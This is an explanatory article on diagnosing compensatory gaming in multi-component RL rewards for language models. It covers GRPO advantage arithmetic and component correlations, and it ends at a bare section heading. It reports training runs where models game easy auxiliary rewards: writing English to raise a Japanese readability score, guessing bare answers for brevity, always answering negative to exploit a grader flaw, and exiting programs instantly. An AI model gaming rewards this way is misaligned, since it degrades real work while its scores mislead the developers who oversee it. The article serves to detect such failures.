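# Diagnosing compensatory gaming by scoring each reward component separately

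## How a combined score can hide a loss

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting each part of a language model's score separately instead of as one combined number. It matters most in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which some procedure scores the model's responses and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often build the score, or reward, from several components, such as correctness and brevity, or helpfulness and safety. Training pushes up the composite reward, usually a weighted sum of the components, which can rise while one of them falls. Compensatory gaming occurs when gains on an easy component outweigh a loss on one that matters, leaving the model worse by its designers' own aims.

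### Where the reward comes from

Researchers call the model in training the policy because it works as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several ways to score the policy's responses. A learned reward model is a language model fitted to human choices between pairs of responses, and it outputs one number for a new response. A rule-based reward comes from a program, such as an answer checker for mathematics or a set of tests for code. A judge is a language model that scores or compares responses according to written instructions. When no program can check the answer, developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria. In what *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls explicit aggregation, the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is a normalised weighted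 sum of those answers.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that developers combine rewards because no single signal captures everything they want. The paper distinguishes a primary reward for the task's main goal from auxiliary rewards that shape how the model meets it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that separate components measure behaviour more finely, and that a developer can retrain or swap one without changing the others.

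Combined scores range from simple to elaborate. DeepSeek-AI trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, used five components to train an agent that answers questions by searching. One rewarded overlap with the reference answer, another rewarded answers that drew on the retrieved passages, and three penalized excessive tool calls, repeated queries and malformed requests. All five counted toward the total even when the answer was wrong.

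What happens to the components during training depends on the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common one, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces that response. Suppose the reward gives one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer, and a group holds three responses. The correct but long response earns 1, the wrong but short response earns 1, and the wrong, long response earns 0. GRPO gives each of the first two an advantage of about +0.71 and the third −1.41. The update doesn't distinguish a point for correctness from a point for brevity, and Li and colleagues prove for a simplified setting that training then drifts toward whichever point is easier to earn.

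Developers also watch the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Many set-ups subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy close to the starting model. KL divergence measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a policy that has become safer can have the same value as one that has become useless.

### The arithmetic of a weighted sum

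For a composite with fixed weights, the accounting is exact. Write R for the composite, rₖ for component k and wₖ for its weight. Then

ΔR = w₁Δr₁ + w₂Δr₂ + … + wₖΔrₖ

The change in the total score is the weighted sum of the changes in its components. This holds for a single response, and also for averages over a set of prompts if every component applies to every prompt.

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on helpfulness and safety, each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted one half.

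| Component | Weight | Before | After | Change | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Composite | | 0.65 | 0.76 | | +0.11 |

A chart of the composite shows steady progress from 0.65 to 0.76. With the same safety gain, helpfulness could have fallen to 0.40 before the composite returned to 0.65. Whether the composite improves also depends on the weights. With 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, the same two models score 0.680 and 0.676, a slight decline. Their scores are equal at a helpfulness weight of about 0.79.

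The simple identity does not hold for several common designs. Moskovitz and colleagues propose weights that the algorithm adjusts during training, so part of any change in the total comes from the weights rather than the model. Other developers replace the sum because it lets gains in one component offset losses in another. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the gains in a weighted sum as "mutually compensatory", and its method sets the reward to zero when a response fails an essential criterion, however well it does on the extras. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026), a paper on plasma control, criticizes weighted sums for the same reason and uses a smooth minimum that the worst component dominates. Under such rules, a component's contribution depends on the values of the others, so fixed-weight accounting no longer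 applies, though the component scores can still be logged. A judge that reads the whole rubric and returns one overall score, which *Rubrics as Rewards* calls implicit aggregation, produces no component scores to log.

A combined score can also hide a loss when its components apply to different prompts. In the later training of DeepSeek-R1, each general prompt belonged either to a helpfulness set or to a safety set, and the response received only the matching reward. Although no single response received both rewards, the policy could still make up for poor helpfulness on one set with good safety on the other by becoming more cautious on all prompts. The average reward in such a design also changes when the mix of prompts changes, even if the model stays the same.

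### Four readings of a falling component

Splitting the score into +0.15 and −0.04 shows that safety rose and helpfulness fell, but not that one change caused the other or that the loss matters. At least four explanations are consistent with these changes.

Designers may knowingly accept a loss in one component in exchange for a gain in another. DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency reward to stop its model from mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. In an ablation (a comparison run with that component left out), the company found that the reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because it made the output easier to read.

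Weights seldom record considered preferences, so equal weights are weak evidence that the designers value a point of safety and a point of helpfulness equally, or that they would accept every such trade. Li and colleagues describe the combining step as an engineering choice that teams tune for each project, and Moskovitz and colleagues note that finding the weights requires searching for the combination that best tracks the real evaluation. A limit that the designers wrote down before the run, such as a minimum helpfulness score, is better evidence of what they would accept.

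The fall may instead be compensatory gaming. Li and colleagues formally define a closely related failure, which they call multi-reward hacking. The definition requires a "true reward", the standard the designers care about, which the training algorithm never receives. The composite exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy that maximises it, some other policy scores lower on the composite but higher on the true reward. They attribute the failure to the aggregate and not to any individual component, so correctness and brevity can both be sound measures and still combine badly. In practice nobody has the policy that maximises the composite, so evaluators look for the same reversal between two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

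The paper's example is to find the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. A model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens (word fragments) and reached the right answer, 4. The model trained on correctness plus an auxiliary reward for brevity used eight tokens and gave only its answer, 1, which was wrong.

That pairing is also a reason to do a comparison run, since before-and-after scores don't show what would have happened without the suspect component. Suppose a run on helpfulness alone, from the same starting model and for the same number of steps, raised helpfulness from 0.70 to 0.74. Adding the safety reward would then have lowered the final helpfulness score by 0.12, not 0.08. If the helpfulness-only run also ended at 0.62, the safety reward would not explain the drop, and the developer should look for the cause elsewhere in training.

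A third possibility is that a component score is faulty. A helpfulness model that favors long answers would score a policy lower just for becoming more concise, even if its answers were equally helpful. DeepSeek-AI tried to prevent this bias by matching the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the data for its helpfulness model. Faults can also produce false gains, which are more dangerous because people are less likely to investigate an apparent improvement. In an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of test responses that an automatic checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% during GRPO training, while the share that was actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Splitting the reward into components would not have exposed this problem, because the checker's score was itself the faulty component. Detecting it requires a held-out measure, which is a score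 of the same outputs that training did not use.

The fall may also be noise. Suppose each helpfulness score in the invented example is the average of yes-or-no verdicts on 200 prompts, and each checkpoint gets a fresh set of prompts. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.047, so a fall of 0.08 is 1.7 standard errors and would not pass a conventional significance test. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error drops to 0.015 and the same fall is hard to dismiss as noise. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that generate formal descriptions of workflows, reports its components in enough detail for this check. Shifting the reward's weight toward pragmatic quality (roughly, how easy the description is to understand) raised that quality by 0.023 and lowered syntactic quality by 0.079, both with adjusted p-values below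 0.001.

Judges add noise to the scores, in addition to the chance variation from the choice of prompts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards for medical advice, measured this noise by rewording answers without changing their meaning and scoring them again. The rewards moved by about one point on a scale of 100, so a change of that size in a component doesn't need an explanation. By contrast, naming a concrete medical item without analyzing it gained 7.3 points in the same test. Neither check covers variation between training runs, which a developer can measure only by repeating the run with different random seeds.

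### Three levels of disaggregation

Evaluators can break down a combined score by the component scores used in training, by independent measures of the same qualities, and by type of prompt.

The component scores from training are the easiest to get, since the system already computes them and a developer need only save them. Verma's debugging guide recommends checking them first, along with auditing what the model is doing, when the reward goes up and a separate evaluation goes down. Verma learned this from the search agent, whose training score climbed to about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. Component logs can show where a gain in one component offsets a loss in another, but they are weak evidence about quality because training optimizes those same numbers. Lambert connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure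 stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Independent measures of the same qualities are free of that pressure to the extent that they differ from the reward. An evaluator can change only the judge, to test whether the policy has learned one scorer's quirks, or only the criteria, to test whether the checklist left something out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes only the criteria. It has one judge score the same medical answers twice, once on the kind of detailed criteria that training rewarded and once on physician-written criteria that training never used, so any gap between the two results must come from the criteria. Convenience often limits how independent the second measure is. Moskovitz and colleagues could not afford human ratings for every run, so they averaged several automatic metrics of wording and variety and treated the result as the truth.

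Either kind of score is still an average over prompts, and breaking it down by type of prompt can reverse its meaning. Suppose the model whose helpfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.62 was tested on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones, and that its helpfulness initially averaged 0.725 on the ordinary requests and 0.60 on the harmful ones. In one version, the ordinary requests stay at 0.725 and the harmful ones drop to 0.20, because the model has begun to decline them and the scorer counts a refusal as unhelpful. Most designers would want this change. In another version, the harmful requests stay at 0.60 and the ordinary ones drop to 0.625. The model has become less helpful to users with legitimate questions, perhaps through over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Both versions average 0.62, so if the safety scores also match, their component scores are identical.

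Noise is again a problem for finer breakdowns. With 1,000 prompts in total, a fall of 0.08 is nearly four standard errors. Splitting those prompts into twenty topics of 50 each raises the standard error for a single topic to about 0.09, which is larger than the fall.

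## What theory predicts about the separate scores

GRPO's advantage is a simple function of the component scores, so a developer can partly predict before training which scores to watch. A component is more likely to lose out if its scores vary little between responses, or if the model earns its reward less reliably than a competing component's. These two predictions rest on different assumptions and don't always agree.

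### Components with a wide spread dominate

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each component correlates with the advantage. Take a group of responses to one prompt. Let component i have standard deviation σᵢ within the group, and let the total reward have standard deviation σ. Then

Corr(rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the sum of component i's covariances with the other components. The proof takes only a few lines. The advantage is the total minus one constant and divided by another, so it has the same correlation with a component as the total does. A component's covariance with a sum that includes it is its own variance plus its covariances with the rest, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives the formula.

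When the components are independent, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. Suppose two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their variances add to 26, so σ is about 5.10, and the correlations are 1/5.10 ≈ 0.20 and 5/5.10 ≈ 0.98. The second reward almost completely determines which responses GRPO reinforces. Ichihara and colleagues propose normalising each component separately within the group before adding them. Both components then have a standard deviation of 1, and both correlations become 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

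A component's weight matters only through its effect on the spread of that component's score. A component with a standard deviation of 5 and a weight of 0.2 has the same influence as one with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, so the formula must use the weighted scores. A score's nominal range can be a misleading guide to its spread. Ichihara and colleagues trained translation models on BLEURT, a measure of translation quality, and jReadability, a measure of how easy Japanese text is to read. On literary texts translated by a Llama model, BLEURT had a standard deviation of 0.065 and jReadability 0.204. If the two were independent and varied that much within each group, their correlations with the advantage would be 0.30 and 0.95. However, these standard deviations describe variation across different source texts, while the theorem applies to variation among responses to the same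 text.

For a pass-or-fail component, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. It peaks at 0.5 when half the responses pass. A correctness reward that the model earns on 2% of its attempts has a standard deviation of 0.14. Combined with an independent brevity reward that has a 50% pass rate, it would correlate with the advantage at only 0.27, compared with 0.96 for brevity. The reward for a hard task therefore has little influence at first, even if the designers consider it important.

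Training does little to improve a component whose correlation with the advantage is low. It generally pushes the component down only if that correlation is negative, which requires a conflict with the other components. Suppose the rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 correlate with each other at −0.5. The narrower reward's correlation with the advantage is then (1 − 2.5)/√21 ≈ −0.33, so GRPO on average reinforces responses that score worse on it. In this example, the narrower reward's correlation with the advantage becomes negative when the correlation between the two rewards drops below −0.2. With separate normalisation, both rewards would correlate with the advantage at 0.50.

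Conflict between components also makes the updates larger. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the variance of a total reward equals the sum of its components' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. Negative covariances therefore shrink the total's standard deviation, which GRPO divides by to compute the advantage. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated, a response whose total is 0.5 above the group mean gets an advantage of 0.35. If the rewards correlate at −0.8, the same response gets 0.79. In the paper's example of four responses and three rewards, the reward with the largest scale supplies 91.1% of the total's variance. The formula from *MO-GRPO* gives that reward a correlation of about 0.98 with the advantage, and each of the other two a correlation of about 0.31.

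Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats high within-group variance as a sign of a stronger learning signal and deliberately gives such components more weight. That is reasonable if the variance reflects real differences in quality, but less so if it comes from a noisy judge or an arbitrary scale. The dispute matters less to someone reading logs, because multiplying out DVAO's weights gives the same centred total as GRPO, divided by a different constant, and CorrGRPO also changes only the divisor. Within a group, both methods therefore have exactly the same component correlations as ordinary GRPO.

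### Computing the correlation from logs

The theorem assumes an infinitely large group. In a real group the same formula holds with sample variances and covariances, which differ from group to group. The simplest way to apply it is to correlate a component's scores with the total scores of the same responses. This requires logging each response's prompt and all its component scores.

In the following invented group, correctness is worth 0 or 1 and brevity from 0 to 3.

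| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 |
| Correct, medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong, very short | 0 | 3 | 3 | +1.41 |

Correctness correlates with the advantage at −0.71 and brevity at +0.95. Training would discourage the long correct answer and reinforce the shortest wrong one. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct response can receive a negative advantage when its total reward falls below the group mean.

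The correlation from a single group is too noisy to rely on. With eight responses, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.38, but averaging over 256 prompts reduces that to about 0.02. Some groups will have no correlation to average because every response got the same score on the component. These groups are worth counting separately, split by whether all the responses passed or all failed, because when all of them fail on correctness, the auxiliary rewards alone determine the update.

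Standard training logs may not be enough for this calculation. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, lists the mean and standard deviation of each reward function, and the standard deviation of the summed reward over the full batch. With two components, a developer could calculate a covariance from batch-wide standard deviations, but it would include differences between prompts, which GRPO removes by subtracting each group's mean. For example, if a model answers easy prompts correctly and briefly but hard ones incorrectly and at length, the correctness and brevity scores can rise together across the batch even if longer answers are more often correct on each prompt.

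### Different mixtures can get the same advantage

GRPO also discards information when it adds the components together. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate this with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, so that each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. For the totals (0, 1), the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. For (0, 2), the mean and the standard deviation both double, to 1 and 1.41, and the advantages stay the same. (The paper's standard deviation divides by n − 1. Dividing by n would give −1 and +1 in each case.)

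| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | Each reward normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| (0, 2) | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| (1, 2) | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |

Under GRPO, a response that is both correct and brief gains no more over a complete failure than one that is only brief. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that for any number of components, the advantage depends on them only through their weighted total.

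GDPO, Liu and colleagues' method, normalises each reward separately, much as MO-GRPO does. It distinguishes passing one test from passing two, but doesn't always distinguish which test a response passed. If one response is correct and long and the other is wrong and short, each response's two normalised scores cancel, so both get an advantage of zero. With equal weights, the advantages are also zero in a three-response example from Liu and colleagues, although they write that GDPO would assign non-zero ones. The first two responses earn only one reward and the third earns only the other, so the normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for one reward and the opposite for the other, which add up to zero. Li and colleagues prove that all advantages are zero in any group where every response earns exactly one of the two rewards.

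In more varied groups, separate normalisation gives a larger advantage to whichever success is rarer. Suppose two of four responses are only correct, one is only brief, and one is neither. GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of 0.58, while separate normalisation gives 0.42 to the correct ones and 0.73 to the brief one. This protects correctness when correct answers are scarce but works against it when they are common. Equal influence also doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Jiang and colleagues' mathematics tests, average accuracy fell from 25.8% before training to 13.4% after training with GDPO, with 97.8% of responses within the length limit.

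Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also cancel the weights. Suppose all four responses to a hard prompt are wrong, one of them is short, and brevity has a weight of 0.1. The totals are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, so the short response gets an advantage of 1.73. It would get the same advantage with a weight of 0.001. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves this cancellation for groups in which every attempt fails the main task and the auxiliary reward accounts for nearly all the remaining variation. Wang's experiments rewarded agents for predicting what they would observe next, and training collapsed at all three weights tested, which spanned a tenfold range. Wang concludes that the danger depends less on the size of an auxiliary reward than on whether it keeps varying within groups while dominating the advantage.

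### When the easier behaviour is also more reliable

A component can lose out even when the rewards' scales match and the scores are sound. Li and colleagues show this with a model of a single prompt and two pass-or-fail rewards, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. The policy chooses among three actions. One earns nothing. The auxiliary action always earns the brevity reward and also earns the correctness reward with probability η. The primary action earns both rewards with probability η. If it doesn't earn both, it earns the correctness reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ. They call η the compatibility of the rewards and ρ the primary success rate.

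With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the primary action is correct with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

| | Auxiliary action | Primary action |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of earning correctness | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Chance of earning brevity | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Average of the two rewards | 0.550 | 0.505 |
| True reward (0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity) | 0.190 | 0.829 |

The auxiliary action scores 0.045 higher than the primary action on the average of the two rewards. Both actions are equally likely to earn both rewards, but when they don't, the auxiliary action always earns one, while the primary action earns one only nine times in ten. If the designers care about correctness nine times as much as brevity, the primary action, which they prefer, is worth 0.83, and the auxiliary action, which training favors, is worth 0.19.

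Theorem 1 of the paper applies to any combining rule that treats the two rewards interchangeably, gives a higher combined reward for one success than for none, and never gives a lower one for two than for one. Under any such rule, if η and ρ are both below 1, the average GRPO update drives the probability of the auxiliary action towards 1 from any starting policy, even one that is much more likely to take the primary action.

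The proof shows that raising a response's own reward never lowers its advantage if the rest of the group stays the same. The random outcomes of the two actions can be paired so that the auxiliary action never does worse than the primary one and sometimes does better. The auxiliary action therefore has the higher expected advantage at every stage. The policy can still shift toward the primary action for a while, because a policy that chooses an action more often also reinforces it more often, but the auxiliary action eventually becomes the more likely choice.

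The argument holds even without measurement error, as long as the total gives equal credit for successes that are not equally easy to get. Whether the outcome counts as compensatory gaming depends on what the designers want. If their true reward puts weight w_P on correctness and w_A on brevity, the primary action is better exactly when ρw_P is greater than w_A. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a success rate of 0.5, ρw_P is only 0.3, so training moves in the direction the designers would choose.

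The paper's calculations suggest that giving brevity a smaller weight works on easy prompts. They use groups of eight and assume that no response can earn both rewards. When ρ is at least 0.75, any brevity weight below the correctness weight protects the primary action. At ρ = 0.5, the brevity weight has to be below 0.52 or 0.29 times the correctness weight, depending on the starting policy. At ρ = 0.2, the auxiliary action wins even when the brevity weight is a thousandth of the correctness weight, because so many groups contain no correct response, and in those groups the division cancels the brevity weight. Since real training sets mix easy and hard prompts, one fixed weight is unlikely to be safe for all of them.

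The model is much simpler than real training. It has one prompt, three actions and yes-or-no rewards, replaces random updates with their average, and omits the KL penalty. With only one prompt, it can't show whether success on easy prompts helps with hard ones, which might happen in a language model because training on one prompt changes the responses to others. The theorem describes the eventual outcome, which could take much longer to reach than a real run lasts. With the values in the table, a policy that starts at 45% primary, 5% auxiliary and 50% neither needs 10,235 updates at the paper's chosen step size to reach 99% auxiliary, and other settings need about a million. The proof extends to Dr.GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, but not to separate normalisation. In calculations for that method with ρ = 0.9, the auxiliary action still won when compatibility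 was below 0.18. Above that, the result depended on the starting policy.

The model also shows a weakness in the correlation test. Correctness can correlate positively with the advantage while the policy is abandoning the primary action, so a positive correlation is no reason to dismiss a falling correctness score. Suppose the policy chooses the primary and auxiliary actions half the time each. With the table's values, the *MO-GRPO* formula gives correlations with the advantage of 0.38 for correctness and 0.37 for brevity. These are nearly equal, but by the theorem the policy is on its way to abandoning the primary action. Part of the correlation comes from chance. When two responses use the same action and only one happens to be correct, the correct one gets a higher advantage, but the difference doesn't teach the policy to choose a better action.

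### The expected order of events

In Li and colleagues' model, switching completely from the primary action to the auxiliary one lowers correctness from 0.91 to 0.10 and raises brevity from 0.10 to 1.00. The average of the two rises only from 0.505 to 0.550, which would look like slow progress on a chart of the combined score.

The easy component typically rises first, because the policy can already score well on it or needs to learn very little to do so. The hard component then falls as easy responses displace the ones that were solving the task. The total keeps rising because the gain is larger than the loss. Li and colleagues report this order in their training runs.

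The early trend can vary with the starting policy. In the calculation that starts at 45% primary and 5% auxiliary, the primary action first displaces the action that earns nothing, and the auxiliary action takes over later. Correctness would rise, peak and then fall, so an early improvement in the hard component doesn't rule out a later loss.

Once the easy component reaches its maximum, correctness can recover if the policy still produces some responses that solve the problem within the constraint. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that an auxiliary reward drops out of the GRPO advantage once it is constant, so only correctness drives the updates. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the length reward reached its ceiling within about 100 steps while correctness dipped. Correctness later recovered, more fully with GDPO than with GRPO. If the policy produces almost no attempts at the task,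 there are few successes to reinforce, and correctness stays low while the easy component remains at its maximum.

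## Training runs that log each reward separately

A developer can check these predictions by recording every component throughout a training run. Several research groups have published such records, often with comparison runs that left out one of the rewards. In some records, a component collapses while the total rises. In others, a component falls and the model still improves, or every component rises and the model ends up far worse than it would have with simpler training.

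### What to record

The basic record is each component's average at every step, before any weights or conditions change it. Some developers grant a secondary reward only when the main one succeeds. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, a response earns no format reward unless its accuracy reward is positive. Accurate responses are always well formatted, so the conditioned format reward equals 1 exactly when accuracy is positive. A chart of that reward wouldn't show whether inaccurate responses were well formatted, so a developer who wants to know needs to log the unconditioned score.

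Separate curves also help catch bugs. The same paper describes a mistake in setting up the rewards that reduces multi-reward training to a single reward. The total can still rise after this mistake, but the components left out of training won't necessarily improve.

The log should also include each component's spread within its group, since a wide spread gives a component more influence on GRPO's updates. In a translation run charted by Ichihara and colleagues, the standard deviation of readability stayed above that of accuracy throughout, and readability was the score that training raised. *ORPG* (2026), which trains models to be both useful and harmless, records the root mean square of each component's advantage, a measure of how strongly that component influences the policy. Late in training, the full method had a value of 0.89 for usefulness and an average usefulness reward of 1.52, compared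 with 0.52 and 1.15 for a version without its two main mechanisms. The paper considers the two numbers together because a strong influence on the policy does not by itself mean that the component's reward has improved.

Averages also don't show how often one response satisfies several rewards at once. One model that Li and colleagues trained was correct 28.2% of the time and short 55.0% of the time. With those averages, the share of responses that were both could have been anything from zero to 28.2%, and it was actually 16.4%. Another 11.8% were correct but long, 38.6% were short but wrong, and 33.2% were neither correct nor short. For two pass-or-fail rewards, these four shares cover every combination of outcomes, and the developer can calculate both averages from them.

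Charts can hide changes that the log records. Hu and colleagues plot every component, the total and a joint reward, but they smooth the curves with a decay factor of 0.6, which would shrink a one-step drop to about 40% of its size. Liu and colleagues plot the median and interquartile range of five tool-calling runs, and a single collapsed run would barely affect either. Training and test curves also may not be comparable. In *ORPG*, the training curves show rescaled rewards on training prompts, while the evaluation uses raw scores on other prompts, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

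### When a falling component matters

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese. The reward was the sum of BLEURT (accuracy) and jReadability (ease of reading). As a held-out measure, they had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's translations with those it produced before training, judging both qualities. The table shows two of the three models, trained with either GRPO or their own method, MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately.

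| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |

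GRPO changed the scores of Llama and Sarashina in almost the same way. The total reward rose by 0.18 and 0.12, and accuracy fell by 0.05 and 0.04. Yet the judge rated Llama's translations worse than before and Sarashina's better. A developer with only the component scores would have had no good reason to reject one model and keep the other. The third model, Qwen, lost 0.02 in accuracy, and its translations were rated about as good as before, with a win rate of 53.0%.

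jReadability penalizes difficult Japanese words, and Llama's outputs show that the model learned to avoid them by writing in English. In the paper's example, the English output scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 for accuracy, compared with 0.69 for a Japanese translation of the same text. Because the BLEURT scores of a translation and a non-translation differ by so little, a drop of a few hundredths in the average can mean that many outputs have failed completely.

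A second experiment, on translation into Chinese, measured how common this was. GRPO raised the share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, and the win rate was 33.2%. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for non-Chinese text to the readability score and trained again. The share fell to 1.2%, accuracy ended at 0.70 (the starting model's was 0.69), and the win rate rose to 71.5%. Because they changed only the readability component, the result is good evidence that a loophole in that component caused the loss of accuracy.

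Sarashina's 66% win rate doesn't show that the gain was worth the lost accuracy. When Ichihara and colleagues trained the same model on BLEURT alone, it scored 0.70. GRPO on the combined reward scored 0.08 lower than that, which is twice the 0.04 drop from the model's score before training. MO-GRPO reached 0.69 and also improved readability, so most of the loss was avoidable. The win rate comes from one automatic judge, and Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human evaluation.

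The size of the trade-off between accuracy and readability also depended on the number of responses per group, a setting separate from the rewards. With two responses per group, GRPO improved Sarashina on both scores, to 0.67 for accuracy and 0.77 for readability. With six, readability reached 0.87 but accuracy dropped to 0.64.

### A loss that before-and-after scores miss

Experiments by Li and colleagues show why the choice of baseline matters. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps and tested it on 1,498 other problems. One run rewarded only correct answers. A second averaged that reward with a reward for responses under 200 tokens. A third used their own method, which rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. In the table, pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts, and each response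 falls into exactly one of the four rows below it.

| | Starting model | Correctness only | Correctness plus brevity | Brevity only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 497 | 310 | 9 | 175 |
| pass@4 | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
| Correct and short | 0.003 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.332 |
| Correct and long | 0.046 | 0.385 | 0.000 | 0.106 |
| Wrong and short | 0.008 | 0.081 | 0.793 | 0.373 |
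| Wrong and long | 0.943 | 0.416 | 0.000 | 0.189 |
| Average of the two rewards | 0.030 | 0.351 | 0.604 | 0.572 |

Compared with the starting model, the model trained with the brevity reward improved on every measure. It solved more problems, gave shorter answers, and produced more responses that were both correct and short. But the model trained only for correctness solved nearly three times as many problems with the same amount of training. The brevity-trained model had stopped reasoning and was filling in a bare answer template with a guess. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version of the experiment, pass@4 barely changed with the brevity reward, going from 0.140 to 0.138, while correctness-only training raised it to 0.481.

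Part of the reason is that the starting model's score is artificially low. Responses were limited to 512 tokens and the starting model's averaged 497, so it must often have been cut off before giving an answer. Li and colleagues measured this effect on a 30-billion-parameter model. With a 512-token limit, the model was cut off 92% of the time and got 5.0% of the problems right. With an 8,192-token limit, it got 67.8% right. A model that guesses within the limit will score higher than one that is cut off before answering, so a developer should also test the starting model with a limit high enough for it to finish.

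The share of responses that are both correct and short would also have been misleading, because it is higher in the collapsed model (0.207) than in the correctness-only model (0.118). Someone who had no use for long answers might prefer the collapsed model. The model in the last column shows that answers can be short without losing so much accuracy. It gives more correct short answers than either of the other two and keeps most of the accuracy, although its average on the two rewards is slightly lower than the collapsed model's.

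Comparison with a correctness-only run can still understate the damage if the problems are too hard. Li and colleagues trained a small Llama model on problems of which it could initially solve about 6%. Correctness-only training raised accuracy to 20.1%. With the brevity reward added, accuracy still reached 17.2%, although the median response was only eight tokens long. A comparison needs problems that the model can learn to solve by working through them.

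Other auxiliary rewards caused losses that were visible without a comparison run. One rewarded any negative final answer, imitating a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative, but the 4-billion-parameter model learned to give a negative answer every time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. In a programming experiment, training on correctness alone raised pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.593. Pass@4 fell to 0.350 when training also rewarded programs for running in under 60 milliseconds. When the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, pass@4 fell to 0.108, and 91.4% of the programs exited almost immediately.

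The 60-millisecond result is less clear-cut than the fall in pass@4 suggests. The share of programs that were both correct and faster than a human reference solution was 0.201 with the speed reward and 0.164 without it. With only 185 test problems, that difference could be chance. If it is real, the model solved fewer problems but solved more of them quickly, which some designers would accept. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 0.103 without the speed reward to 0.043 with it, the opposite of the reward's intended effect.

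These experiments show that training on a combined reward can ruin a model even as the reward rises, but not how often this happens in practice. Li and colleagues invented the auxiliary rewards, and a yes-or-no threshold is unusually easy to satisfy with a trivial answer. Even then, some Llama models trained for brevity kept reasoning within a 128-token limit and got 55% to 62% of the problems right, compared with 76.6% for correctness-only training. The models are also small by current standards, and the effect of size is not consistent enough to extrapolate. With the negative-answer reward, the 30-billion-parameter model matched correctness-only training for most of its run, then fell from about 71% correct to 4.4%. A larger model might take longer to adopt a crude shortcut, or might find one that is harder to notice. Correctness in mathematics is also easy to check, whereas the logged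 score for a quality like helpfulness would depend on a fallible scorer.

### Early dips and late declines

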